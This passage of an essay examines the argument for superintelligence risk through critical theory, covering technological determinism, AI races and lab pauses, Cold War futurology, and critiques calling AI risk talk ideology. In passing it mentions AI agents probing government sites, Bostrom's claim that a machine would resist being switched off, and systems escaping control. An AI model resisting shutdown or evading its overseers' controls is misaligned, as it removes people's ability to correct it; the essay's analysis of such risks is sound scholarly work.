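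Dafoe's account is determinist about outcomes but gives them a social cause, rivalry between groups. A Marxist should recognise the argument, because Marx explained the spread of machinery in much the same way, with factory owners who didn't buy the new loom going out of business. Dafoe's account also implies that the pressure to adopt technology should weaken when the rivalry does. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, found evidence of this among states. Countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion by others, and they have adopted it faster when power was spread among more states and competition was sharper. If they are right, the speed of a technology race depends on political arrangements that politicians can change, though seldom easily.

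Adaptationism fits railways better than superintelligence, because railways strengthened the countries that built them. If premises 3 and 4 are true, a superintelligent system might disempower its builders along with everyone else, leaving rivals no advantage to match. Competitors would keep racing only if they doubted the danger or thought they could control the system. The likelihood of premise 2 therefore depends partly on how many competitors believe the rest of the argument.

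Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, made a similar point in a December 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who call AI an arms race have often not checked whether it has the structure of one, since a competitor who expects the technology to kill whoever builds it first has no reason to race. She also listed valuable technologies that people have held back or slowed, including human cloning, the genetic modification of embryos, geoengineering and, in many countries, nuclear power. The embryo example is useful because no treaty binds the countries concerned. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies in 2018 went to prison, although a state that wanted cleverer citizens might have rewarded him.

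These cases refute the idea that people always build whatever they can, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Most of the technologies on her list disgusted people, made little money, or promised benefits only after decades. Companies can sell AI systems immediately, and the newest systems help programmers write the next ones. These reasons specific to AI make Premise 2 plausible, and a critic who rejects it should dispute them.

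### Who says that AI is inevitable?

Some people in the debate do talk like determinists. For *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) identified 19 executives and investors with the most power over AI and collected 32 long texts in which they discuss its effects on society. He analysed 14 of these texts, published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

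He then marked the statements in each text that express or defend an excessive faith in technology, and those that question it. To score a text, he counted both kinds per 1,000 words, giving stronger statements more weight, and subtracted the questioning total from the faith total. The average was 13.37, on the side of faith, but scores ran from about −23 to 55, with Andreessen at one extreme and a 2023 text by Amodei at the other. Ten of the 14 texts both presented technology as the main or inevitable engine of progress and promised that it will bring a wonderful future. He thinks this combination helps to justify enormous investment and makes people who urge caution seem opposed to progress.

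This is Habermas's technocracy thesis in the words of people who profit from it, and critics of the industry are right to attack it. But the study relied on one researcher, who marked the texts and chose the weights himself. His "engine of progress" category covers statements that technology is essential, primary or inevitable, so the figure of ten is not a count of believers in inevitability. He also found two 2024 texts, by Suleyman and Amodei, that are optimistic but explicitly deny that technology brings progress by itself.

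People who warn about superintelligence have less reason than Andreessen to call it inevitable, because a warning is useless if nobody can prevent the danger. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the laboratories did not pause. Grace's essay, published three months earlier, shows that slowing down was once a minority view even among people who feared superintelligence. She wrote it because many of her colleagues had dismissed slowing down as unrealistic while spending years on technical schemes that were at least as unlikely to work.

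By 2026 heads of AI companies were saying similar things. In September Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators unilaterally. The news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, but said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

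Laboratories also paused some of their work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and its report *Path to Astra* (2026) says it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after further incidents with its agents, it paused training of its most capable models, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

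The pauses show that no law of technology keeps a laboratory from stopping, which is a serious problem for the nomological account. But they are poor evidence that an industry can stop, because companies imposed them on themselves, mostly after something had gone wrong, and most were short. At the end of September President Trump, who had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", vowed never to stifle AI. This is roughly what we would expect from Dafoe's account. Individual competitors can slow down for a while, but they put themselves at a disadvantage unless the others slow down too.

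### Is the "unless" idle?

Premise 2 is that somebody will build superintelligence "unless somebody prevents it". This clause is supposed to keep the premise from being determinist. Critics can reply that if the people who repeat the clause plan as though nobody will ever prevent anything, they are determinists in practice, and the clause only protects them from the charge.

There is evidence for this. Grace's colleagues fit the description before 2022. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A company with such a policy reifies the race it is taking part in. It also turns the practical question of whether anyone should build the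 thing into the technical question of how to build it safely before somebody else does, which is the change Habermas described in 1968.

Dafoe addresses this complaint in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he describes critics who say that talking about AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of their power to choose. He answers that people who want to shape history are worse off with a naive picture of what is possible, and should spend their energy where it will have a lasting effect. This is a fair point, since a campaigner who believes that one good newspaper article will end the race will waste her time. But his answer does not settle who should judge what is possible, and people inside the race may be poor judges of whether others could stop it.

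The critics' reply is a good objection to how some people in AI companies behave, but it fails as an objection to premise 2, which is a prediction about those same people. If the heads of the laboratories mention prevention but plan on the assumption that it won't happen, that casts doubt on their sincerity. It also makes somebody more likely to build a superintelligent system, which strengthens the case for worrying.

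Some critics also treat the race as given. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the fear of superintelligence an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. He attributes the repeated failure of calls for a moratorium to "deep structural forces", chiefly the commercial value of data about people's behaviour. On premise 2 he is closer to determinism than Grace is. He avoids her conclusion by denying the other premises, mainly on the ground that, as of November 2025, nobody had seen an AI system improve itself in a sustained way or act with strategic awareness. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the work is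 still some way from the self-improvement that Good imagined. But El Louadi's argument depends on what had not happened by November 2025, so he would have to keep checking whether it still holds.

### A case against determinism that answers the argument

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025, explicitly rejects technological determinism, especially the idea that AI is itself an agent that decides its own future. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades, but they deny that people should think of it as a separate species.

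Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from adoption by firms and people. Adoption is slow because institutions change slowly. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt the factories around electric power. In risky fields, people also have good reasons to hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. On this account, rapid progress in laboratories doesn't produce rapid change outside them, so even a sudden jump in capability would leave society time to react.

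Narayanan and Kapoor dispute premise 4, the claim that people could not stop such a system, by distinguishing intelligence from power. They argue that a system's danger depends on what it can change in the world, which people decide when they grant it access to bank accounts, machinery or other computers. People can restrict its permissions, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs, much as they learned to control industrial machines far stronger than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much future human work to consist of this kind of control.

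Narayanan and Kapoor answer premise 3 by arguing that if a system had badly mistaken goals, the mistakes would show up early. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a machine that took orders so literally would have failed at much smaller jobs first, and no company would have put it in charge of anything. They also reject the claim that competition always puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. They point out that in the market for driverless taxis, the company with the better safety record did better than a less careful rival.

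They also answer premise 2, and their answer sets them apart from both Grace and the executives. They don't want governments to stop the spread of powerful AI, because that would concentrate it in a few hands and make society more fragile if those few failed. They prefer resilience, which means preparing many institutions to cope with accidents and misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor share the anti-determinism that critics give as a reason for setting superintelligence aside, but they still worked through the argument for superintelligence risk. They could do this because their anti-determinism led them to claims they could check, about how fast hospitals adopt software and whether firms gain by being careless. A critical theorist could add to their case by asking who sets an AI system's permissions and whose interests determine when monitoring it is too expensive.

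Their answer is weakest on time. Slow adoption protects the public from systems that have to pass through hospitals, banks and regulators before they can do much, but it offers less protection from systems that a laboratory uses itself. An AI company can give a new model to its own programmers, with access to its code and computers, on the day the model finishes training, and several of the incidents of 2026 happened during laboratories' own tests. In those cases the company alone decides what the system may do, under the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes.

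## Why does critical theory distrust forecasts of the future?

Premise 2 of the risk argument, that somebody will build superintelligence unless somebody prevents it, is a forecast, and critical theorists distrusted forecasts long before anyone made one about AI. Their distrust combines three positions that date from different periods. They refuse to describe the good society in advance. They refuse to predict the course of society as an astronomer predicts an eclipse. Since the 1960s, they have also refused to adopt the scenarios that planners write for governments and armies. A theorist can hold one of these positions without the others, and it isn't obvious that any of them rules out warning about a catastrophe that people could still prevent.

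### Recipes and graven images

Marx avoided describing socialism but confidently predicted where capitalism was going. In the *Afterword to the Second German Edition* of *Capital* (1873), he laughed off a complaint that he only analysed existing facts and wrote no recipes for the cook-shops of the future. Yet in the preface to the first edition, he had described tendencies "working with iron necessity towards inevitable results" and told German readers that industrial England showed them their own future.

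Benjamin (1940), in *On the Concept of History*, recalled that Jewish tradition forbade people to look into the future and taught them remembrance instead, which broke the soothsayers' spell. His target was the belief that history is on the side of progress. He thought fascism had a chance partly because its opponents held this belief, and so were merely astonished that such things were "still" possible in the twentieth century. He did not reject all forecasting, and had made a conditional forecast with a rough deadline himself. In "Fire Alarm", a short piece in *One-Way Street* (1928), he warned that all would be lost unless the workers abolished the bourgeoisie by an "almost calculable" moment in economic and technical development.

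Adorno explained his refusal to describe a future society in a radio conversation with Ernst Bloch, a Marxist philosopher of hope (*Possibilities of Utopia Today*, Bloch and Adorno, 1964). He found technical dreams that had come true, such as television and faster-than-sound flight, disappointing because each changed one thing and left society as a whole the same. He thought people had lost the ability to imagine that the whole could be different. But he also thought that nobody should paint a picture of that different society, and compared this rule to the biblical commandment against graven images.

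Adorno objected to detailed pictures of utopia because of death. He thought nobody could conceive of utopia without the abolition of death, yet anyone who described a deathless world in detail would be talking as though death didn't exist. Bloch gave a more practical reason. Once a book has described utopia, part of it seems to have arrived already, and readers mistake a tendency for a fact.

Critical theory can still use what Adorno, following Hegel, called determinate negation. The critic shows exactly what is wrong with something that exists, and the fault points towards what ought to exist. Adorno reversed Spinoza's claim that the truth is a sign both of itself and of what is false, saying instead that the false is a sign of itself and of the true. Similarly, a doctor who can't define perfect health can still recognise a broken leg and know roughly how to treat it.

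Adorno saw a problem with his rule that people may speak of utopia only in negatives. They imagine it less and less clearly, and the wish for something different starts to look foolish. He thought this had happened in the Soviet bloc, where the machinery of socialism had become more important than its purpose. He therefore wanted somebody to say concretely what the existing forces of production would make possible. In an older translation of his conversation with Bloch, *Something's Missing*, he adds that neither of them is qualified to say it. The task presumably falls to people who know about machines and economies.

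The ban on images allows warnings, because someone who warns of a catastrophe is pointing at something false, in Adorno's sense, and doesn't have to describe the right society. According to an article in Einblicke, the research magazine of the University of Oldenburg, the ban finds in "the naming of catastrophes the mirror writing of their opposite". Bloch added that hope is always an awareness of danger, because defeat is as possible as victory.

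Determinate negation starts from an existing wrong, such as hunger, which limits what a theorist in Adorno's style can say about a superintelligent machine that nobody has yet encountered. She can still criticise the things that would make such a machine dangerous, many of which already exist, such as the race between companies and the imperfect targets on which they train their systems.

The ban does apply to some talk about superintelligence. Some enthusiasts expect it to cure all diseases and end ageing. Adorno sympathised with the wish, and thought that people who recoiled from the idea of abolishing death were identifying with the world as it is. But he denied that a scientific discovery alone would amount to utopia. Bloch's objection to utopias in books also applies to some stories of doom. A story that gives the month in which machines take over makes a tendency look like a fact, and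 readers may conclude that there is nothing left to do.

### Events that people foresee but do not modify

In "Traditional and Critical Theory", Horkheimer makes a different objection, to studying society the way astronomers study the moon. An astronomer's theory of eclipses has no effect on the moon, but people can read a theory about their own society and then behave differently. If depositors hear an economist predict that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Horkheimer thought that scholars who forgot this taught people to see themselves as "passive participants in a mighty process which may be foreseen but not modified". He thought that claiming events are absolutely necessary amounted in practice to resignation.

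Yet the same essay contains a forecast. Writing in 1937, two years before the Second World War, Horkheimer says that the economy of commodity exchange, after a period of progress, hinders further development and "drives humanity into a new barbarism". He explains in a footnote why the forecast is not resignation. He says that the typical judgment in societies before capitalism is that things are as they are and nobody can change them. In capitalist society, it is that a certain effect will follow under certain conditions. Critical theorists say that it need not be so, that people can change reality, and that the conditions for changing it already exist.

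A warning about superintelligence that includes the words "unless somebody prevents it" has almost the same form. Horkheimer would probably criticise how some people use such warnings. He compared the ordinary scientist to a biologist who explains how an illness destroys the body but considers treating the patient a separate, merely technical matter. Horkheimer thought a theorist of society couldn't separate explanation from action, because the point of understanding the process was to change it. By this standard, a researcher who publishes a 10% probability of human extinction and then goes back to building the systems is behaving like the biologist, while Katja Grace, who argued for slowing AI down, is not.

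Horkheimer's demand is therefore about what a forecaster does with a forecast. He didn't reject conditional forecasts, and he thought parts of his own theory could take this form, such as the claim that rising productivity usually devalues capital. He also said that critical theory preserves and uses ordinary scientific knowledge.

Horkheimer also had to defend his theory against the objection that nobody had ever seen the free society he was working towards. He admitted that nobody could perceive it concretely until it came about, that the test of the theory still lay in the future, and that comparisons with past events would help only a little. So he relied more on constructive thinking than on empirical tests. A theorist who accepts this defence can't dismiss superintelligence just because it has no precedent. She can still ask for good reasons to take it seriously, since the same defence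 could be used for any fantasy, and Horkheimer insisted that the possibility of a free society could be shown from existing productive forces.

His objection also covers only part of the risk argument. Premise 2 is a prediction about society, specifically what companies and states will do, and the people concerned could read it and change course. Premises 3 and 4 are mainly about how a certain kind of machine would behave. Engineers can predict that an overloaded bridge will fall without treating society as a natural mechanism. Critical theorists may doubt such predictions, but Horkheimer's essay gives them no special reason to.

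### How futurology began

Horkheimer wrote before there were experts on the future. The political scientist Ossip Flechtheim suggested the name "futurology" for their subject in the 1940s, while he was teaching at American colleges. He had emigrated after the Nazis dismissed him from his legal training in 1933 and arrested him in 1935. His essay *Futurology* (Flechtheim, 1972), written in the years after Hiroshima and later reprinted by the American writer Alvin Toffler, proposes a science that would combine knowledge about the future from other disciplines. It distinguishes mathematical probability, which works for large numbers of similar cases such as births or insurance claims, from the "degree of credibility" that a rational person would give to a forecast of a unique event. His example of a credible forecast was Friedrich Engels's prediction, a generation before the First World War,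 of trench warfare on two fronts, stalemate in the west and revolution in Russia.

In *Zukünfte. Eine kurze Geschichte der Zukunftsforschung seit 1945* (2017), the historian Elke Seefried traces futures research to the Cold War, when both sides invested heavily in military science. The best-known centre was the RAND Corporation in California, which the US Air Force founded and the Defense Department largely funded. Its researchers used game theory, which analyses decisions in a conflict, and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. They hoped to reproduce systems in computer models and see the results of a decision before anyone took it.

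RAND also developed the Delphi method, which is still in use. Researchers ask a panel of experts by questionnaire what is likely to happen in their field and when. They show everyone the results, ask those who disagree for their reasons, and repeat the questions over several rounds. In a 1964 Delphi study the experts expected, on average, that central "information banks" would be accessible by 1980, that people would fly to Mars by 2000, and that humans and machines would live in some kind of symbiosis by 2020. Most thought it would eventually be possible to feed information directly into the brain. Something like the information banks now exists, but nobody has yet flown to Mars.

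Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, brought this kind of forecasting to a wide public with *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener. Like the Delphi panel, Kahn expected computers to spread everywhere and people to travel to Mars. West Germany had similar enthusiasts. Karl Steinbuch, an engineer in Karlsruhe, predicted that pupils would call up their lessons by telephone from central information banks, so schools could do without many of their teachers.

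These forecasters believed people could shape the future. Seefried (2015), in *Zukünfte*, quotes Olaf Helmer of RAND, who wrote in 1967 that people no longer saw the future as unique and inevitable. There was instead "a multitude of possible futures", whose probabilities experts could estimate and to some extent manipulate. A year later the founders of the Berlin Centre for Futures Research wrote that people must stop being spectators of contemporary history and start shaping the future. Horkheimer had made much the same point about spectators in 1937. Critical theorists therefore couldn't accuse the futurologists simply of treating the future as fixed, and the dispute between them was about who would choose it.

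### The attack of 1968

In his 1968 essay on technology and science, Habermas drew on *The Year 2000*, in which Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. He picked out those that would help someone control other people, including new methods of surveillance, drugs that alter mood and personality, and direct electronic stimulation of the brain. He called such predictions highly controversial, but he thought they showed a real possibility. People must understand a norm to be guided by it, and they can dispute it. With the techniques on Kahn's list, a government could avoid that dispute by steering behaviour directly.

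Habermas attacked the planners' way of thinking, but he still turned a forecast by one of them, Kahn, into a warning. The warning doesn't depend on Kahn's dates, only on states and companies wanting these techniques and scientists working towards them. Anyone who cites Habermas as a reason to ignore technological forecasts has to explain why he took this one seriously.

In the same year Claus Koch published "Kritik der Futurologie" in *Kursbuch*, a magazine edited by the poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger and read by much of the student movement. Left-wing critics feared that knowledge of the future was also a means of ruling. The Berlin centre, for example, wrote reports for the planning department of the Federal Chancellery. According to Seefried, its first chairman was a space engineer, and its staff offered politicians models for education, energy, traffic or cities, as though one method suited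 every subject. A model of traffic flow can predict which roads will be full in ten years, but how many cars a city ought to have is one of Habermas's practical questions. The centre also had little success at first, because political decisions depended on many things its staff could not quantify.

The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas criticised the military version of this thinking in *Abschreckung und Frieden* (1969), a book about nuclear deterrence. Before turning to the year 2000, Kahn had written about how a country could fight and survive a nuclear war. Senghaas argued that each superpower armed itself against the worst it could imagine the other doing, and so reacted mostly to its own picture of the enemy. A scenario can thus help bring about the danger it describes.

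This objection does count against some warnings about superintelligence. If an American official argues for faster development by describing what will happen when China gets there first, Chinese officials can use the speech to argue for the same thing at home. A warning that the builders may lose control weakens the case for racing, as Grace pointed out. Theorists who follow Senghaas would have to ask who a forecaster is speaking to and what the listeners are likely to do. They would also ask who paid for the forecast, since that bears on whether it is ideology. But they would have no reason to reject every forecast of disaster, since Senghaas himself wrote out of fear of nuclear war.

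### Futurists on the left

The critics of 1968 could have drawn on existing left-wing futures research. Seefried calls it the critical-emancipatory school and names Flechtheim, the writer Robert Jungk and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung as members. Many of them had fled or suffered persecution under the Nazis. They agreed that knowledge of the future gives power to those who hold it, and therefore wanted ordinary people to take part in designing the future. They also combined their research with opposition to nuclear weapons. Mankind 2000, an initiative that grew out of the Western peace movement in 1964, brought them into contact with scientists from the socialist countries.

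Flechtheim's early essay is still open to Horkheimer's objection. He writes that if futurology showed that a new world war was inevitable, "we would have no way of preventing these developments". He says the forecast could still be useful, as a weather forecast is, because a lucky few might escape and save some of civilisation's achievements. He allows that an authoritative forecast could change history if the opposing forces were exactly balanced, but thinks they almost never are. His argument is valid for anything truly inevitable, but it does not cover conditional forecasts, which matter most. Seefried points out that a warning can rouse the opposition that stops it from coming true.

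This makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were necessary. Anyone who prevents a catastrophe from AI will face the same argument.

By 1970 Flechtheim was using forecasts to criticise governments. In the chapter *Futurologie*, Flechtheim (1970) examined Soviet leaders' promises. The Communist Party had promised in its 1961 programme that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in production per head by 1970 and would have largely built a communist society by 1980. One official textbook compared Marxism-Leninism to a telescope for looking into the future. It claimed that communists' predictions had been correct "in general" and concluded from this that the theory was completely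 true.

Flechtheim noticed that this closely resembled the technological optimism of Western planners. Soviet leaders said that technical progress would one day make the institutions of rule unnecessary, provided the party stayed in charge until then. They could therefore keep those institutions and keep postponing their abolition. Flechtheim compared the promise to a religious expectation of salvation. Critical theorists say something similar about executives who promise that AI will bring abundance if people trust them with it now. But Flechtheim also examined what Soviet leaders predicted and when it was supposed to happen, so his readers could check the forecast themselves.

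Jungk had come to the subject by writing about the atomic bomb. His *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) tells the story of the scientists who built it, and he later campaigned against nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He also developed the "future workshop", in which ordinary citizens say what is wrong with some part of their lives, imagine how it could be different, and then work out what they could do about it. Adorno would have approved of the first step but worried about the second, because it involves picturing a better life. But Jungk's participants imagined that life together, could see that other groups had imagined something different, and didn't rely on an institute's computer forecasts of which future was likely.

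## Is talk of superintelligence an ideology?

Critics who call the forecast of superintelligence an ideology rarely say what kind of fault they mean. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), a book about Habermas and the Frankfurt School, the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three. A belief can be ideological because of its origin, if people hold it only because of their place in society; because of its function, if it helps some people dominate others; or because it is false or badly supported. The third kind includes some less obvious mistakes, such as taking a social arrangement for a law of nature, taking one group's interest for everybody's, or overlooking that a belief has made itself true. For example, if employers think a certain group is lazy and so give its members only the dullest jobs, those workers will probably do some half-hearted work.

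A belief can have one of these faults without the others. Critics also often treat two beliefs as one. One is a warning that people could build a superintelligent system and lose control of it. The other is a boast that such a system is coming soon, that nobody can stop it, and that the companies now building it should be the ones to look after it. Executives like to combine the two, so it is easy for critics to refute the boast and assume they have refuted the warning too.

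### Where the belief came from

In a December 2025 essay for Noema, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, traces the belief back to the RAND Corporation, whose nuclear strategists treated intelligence as calculation, detached from culture and politics. He follows the idea through Turing's test, which judges a machine only by its behaviour, and Good's intelligence explosion to the rationalists around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute. O'Sullivan says they preferred thought experiments to data and compares the result to medieval theology, though he grants that they clarified some questions about control. In his account, Bostrom's 2014 book then made their ideas respectable, and effective altruists supplied money and jobs.

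In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 the foundation's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators in charge of the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024.

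This helps to explain how an idea that few people had heard of in 2010 reached ministers so quickly, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Critical theorists have a special reason to accept this, because Felix Weil, a young Marxist, got his father to fund the Institute for Social Research from a fortune made in the Argentine grain trade, and nobody thinks this refutes Horkheimer.

The origin of a belief still matters in some cases. Geuss connects ideology with beliefs that people would give up if they learned how they had come to hold them. An investor who expects AGI next year because Sam Altman said so should think again when she remembers that Altman needs investors. She has only his word, and his interests affect how far she can trust it. By contrast, anyone can check Bostrom's argument that a pi-calculating machine has a reason to avoid being switched off, whoever funded it.

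Some of the testimony also comes from people who had something to lose by giving it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely. He may be wrong, but it is hard to argue that he is trying to sell AI.

### Is it badly supported?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind academic papers on AI that escapes control. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases for work linking AI to existential risk or human extinction. They found 188 different items and kept the 81 that dealt mainly with the subject. At least two of the three authors read each one.

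Bareis and colleagues found that many writers assumed what they needed to show. Some treated machine consciousness as a matter of time, or moved from AI to AGI without defining it. Others gave figures for events that have never happened. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, and another put the chance of AGI within a few years at 5%. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers mainly make their authors seem objective. Almost none of the writers discussed chips, investment, data centres or who owns them.

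The complaint about chips and ownership is the best of these. The claim that somebody will build superintelligence unless somebody prevents it is about companies and states, so a forecaster who leaves them out has not supported it. The complaint about consciousness is fair to the papers it concerns but, like Portella's, does not apply to Bostrom's argument. The sample is also skewed. It leaves out books, including Bostrom's, and it leaves out most of the forecasters who do count chips and power stations, because those forecasters publish outside journals. Bareis and colleagues admit that the databases also seem to miss many of the critics.

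In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) test the argument for existential risk against three claims that, in Habermas's theory, speakers implicitly make when they want to reach an understanding with others rather than manipulate them. The claims are that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms they share with their listeners.

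They think talk of superintelligence is false because a machine could not be intelligent at all. Following the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, they argue that people see and think, and that scientists who say the brain sees and thinks confuse a whole with one of its parts. On this view, intelligence belongs to a living body that shares a world with others, so nobody could produce it by arranging matter in the right way.

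On sincerity, they point out that Elon Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause while apparently investing in an AGI company of his own. OpenAI publicly asked for regulation while lobbying to weaken parts of the European AI Act. They also quote Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the United Nations that there was an "expert consensus" about the danger, although experts disagree sharply. On rightness, they object that the argument relies on longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the far future. They see no reason why people harmed by AI now, such as the low-paid Kenyan workers who labelled data for ChatGPT, should accept that view. They conclude that the argument at least partly fails all three tests, although they allow that some people who make it are sincere.

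Musk's and Altman's conduct is good evidence about the two men, but a speaker's bad faith doesn't make his reasons bad. Habermas thought people should settle disputed claims about facts by asking for reasons and examining them. Westerstrand and colleagues do examine the reasons, but they mostly discuss consciousness and understanding. Like Bender's argument about meaning, their discussion leaves Bostrom's claim about skill at planning largely unanswered.

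Loi and colleagues object to the arithmetic in some warnings. A longtermist multiplies the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake, including future ones. If there could be a trillion future people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction counts as a million deaths, which outranks most harms now happening. The calculation leaves out rights and dignity because nobody knows what number to give them, yet it looks neutral because almost everybody opposes extinction.

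This is a fair case of ideology in Geuss's sense, since it presents one disputed moral theory as plain arithmetic. But the warning doesn't depend on it. Even without counting anyone unborn, a 1% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive comes to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War.

Loi and colleagues reply that the 1% is only an opinion, because experts who guess at unprecedented events aren't measuring a frequency, as people can by tossing a coin many times. They are right, and Flechtheim had drawn the same distinction. But not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is tiny. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about public discussion of risk, the Washington Post called the danger from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Any disaster that hasn't happened yet is hypothetical, and the worse it would be, the surer people need to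 be that it won't happen before they ignore it.

Critics also charge that nobody can check the forecast. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which rises quickly and ends in disappointment within a few years, from "deep hype". In deep hype, promoters promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time, so no disappointment ever quite refutes them. They also leave the product undefined. According to reports Belsunces Gonçalves cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved when it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. O'Sullivan adds that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century.

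This is true of many promises but not of all forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. That date is fixed and now close. One result cannot prove a 50% estimate wrong, but people can judge the accuracy of many such estimates together, as they do with weather forecasts. Critics who want better forecasts could ask for more like Legg's, with a date, a probability and a definition of AGI that doesn't depend on revenue.

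### Whom does it serve?

O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of catastrophe set themselves up as humanity's guardians. If the danger is enormous and only they understand it, they seem to need vast funding and very little interference. He thinks their safety teams provide moral cover, since ordinary rules about software used in hiring look trivial beside work on saving the species. Belsunces Gonçalves gives the example of Altman, whose company OpenAI is trying to build AGI. Another of his companies, Worldcoin, offers identity checks and financial services for the world that AGI will create, so he has something to sell whether people welcome AGI or fear it.

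Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a business because it costs nothing today. The profits continue as long as AI stays under control, and they will no longer matter if losing control of it kills everyone.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find it odd that AI companies would exaggerate the dangers of their own products. Executives usually play down such dangers, as those at tobacco and energy companies did, and a company that keeps saying its product might kill everybody invites government regulation.

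In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of the largest models and made developers liable for catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned Congress about the dangers of AI the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked the risks of smaller models. So the warning was useful to OpenAI only until legislators wrote it into a bill. This supports the suspicion that Altman's warnings were partly for show, but it also counts against the idea that the warning itself protects companies like his.

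### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the function that talk of superintelligence serves most often argue that it distracts from other problems. Roytburg and Miller connected this argument with the split between safety and ethics researchers. Many experts accept the argument. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes their subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

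Swoboda and colleagues divide the argument into two steps. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment, lets executives dominate policy debate, and turns corporate messages and legislation towards the future. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. They find little support for the first step. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it probably explains the increase in warnings too. Companies also still worry about present embarrassments. In February 2024, for example, Google withdrew its image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

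They argue against the second step that attention isn't a fixed sum, since people who worry about one danger of AI may become more alert to others. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, an engineer who removes prejudice from training data may do nothing to stop a later system from escaping control. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause, and this is a reason to check the argument independently.

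Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the charge on the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with opening sentences, one group on catastrophe, one on present harms and one on benefits, while a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

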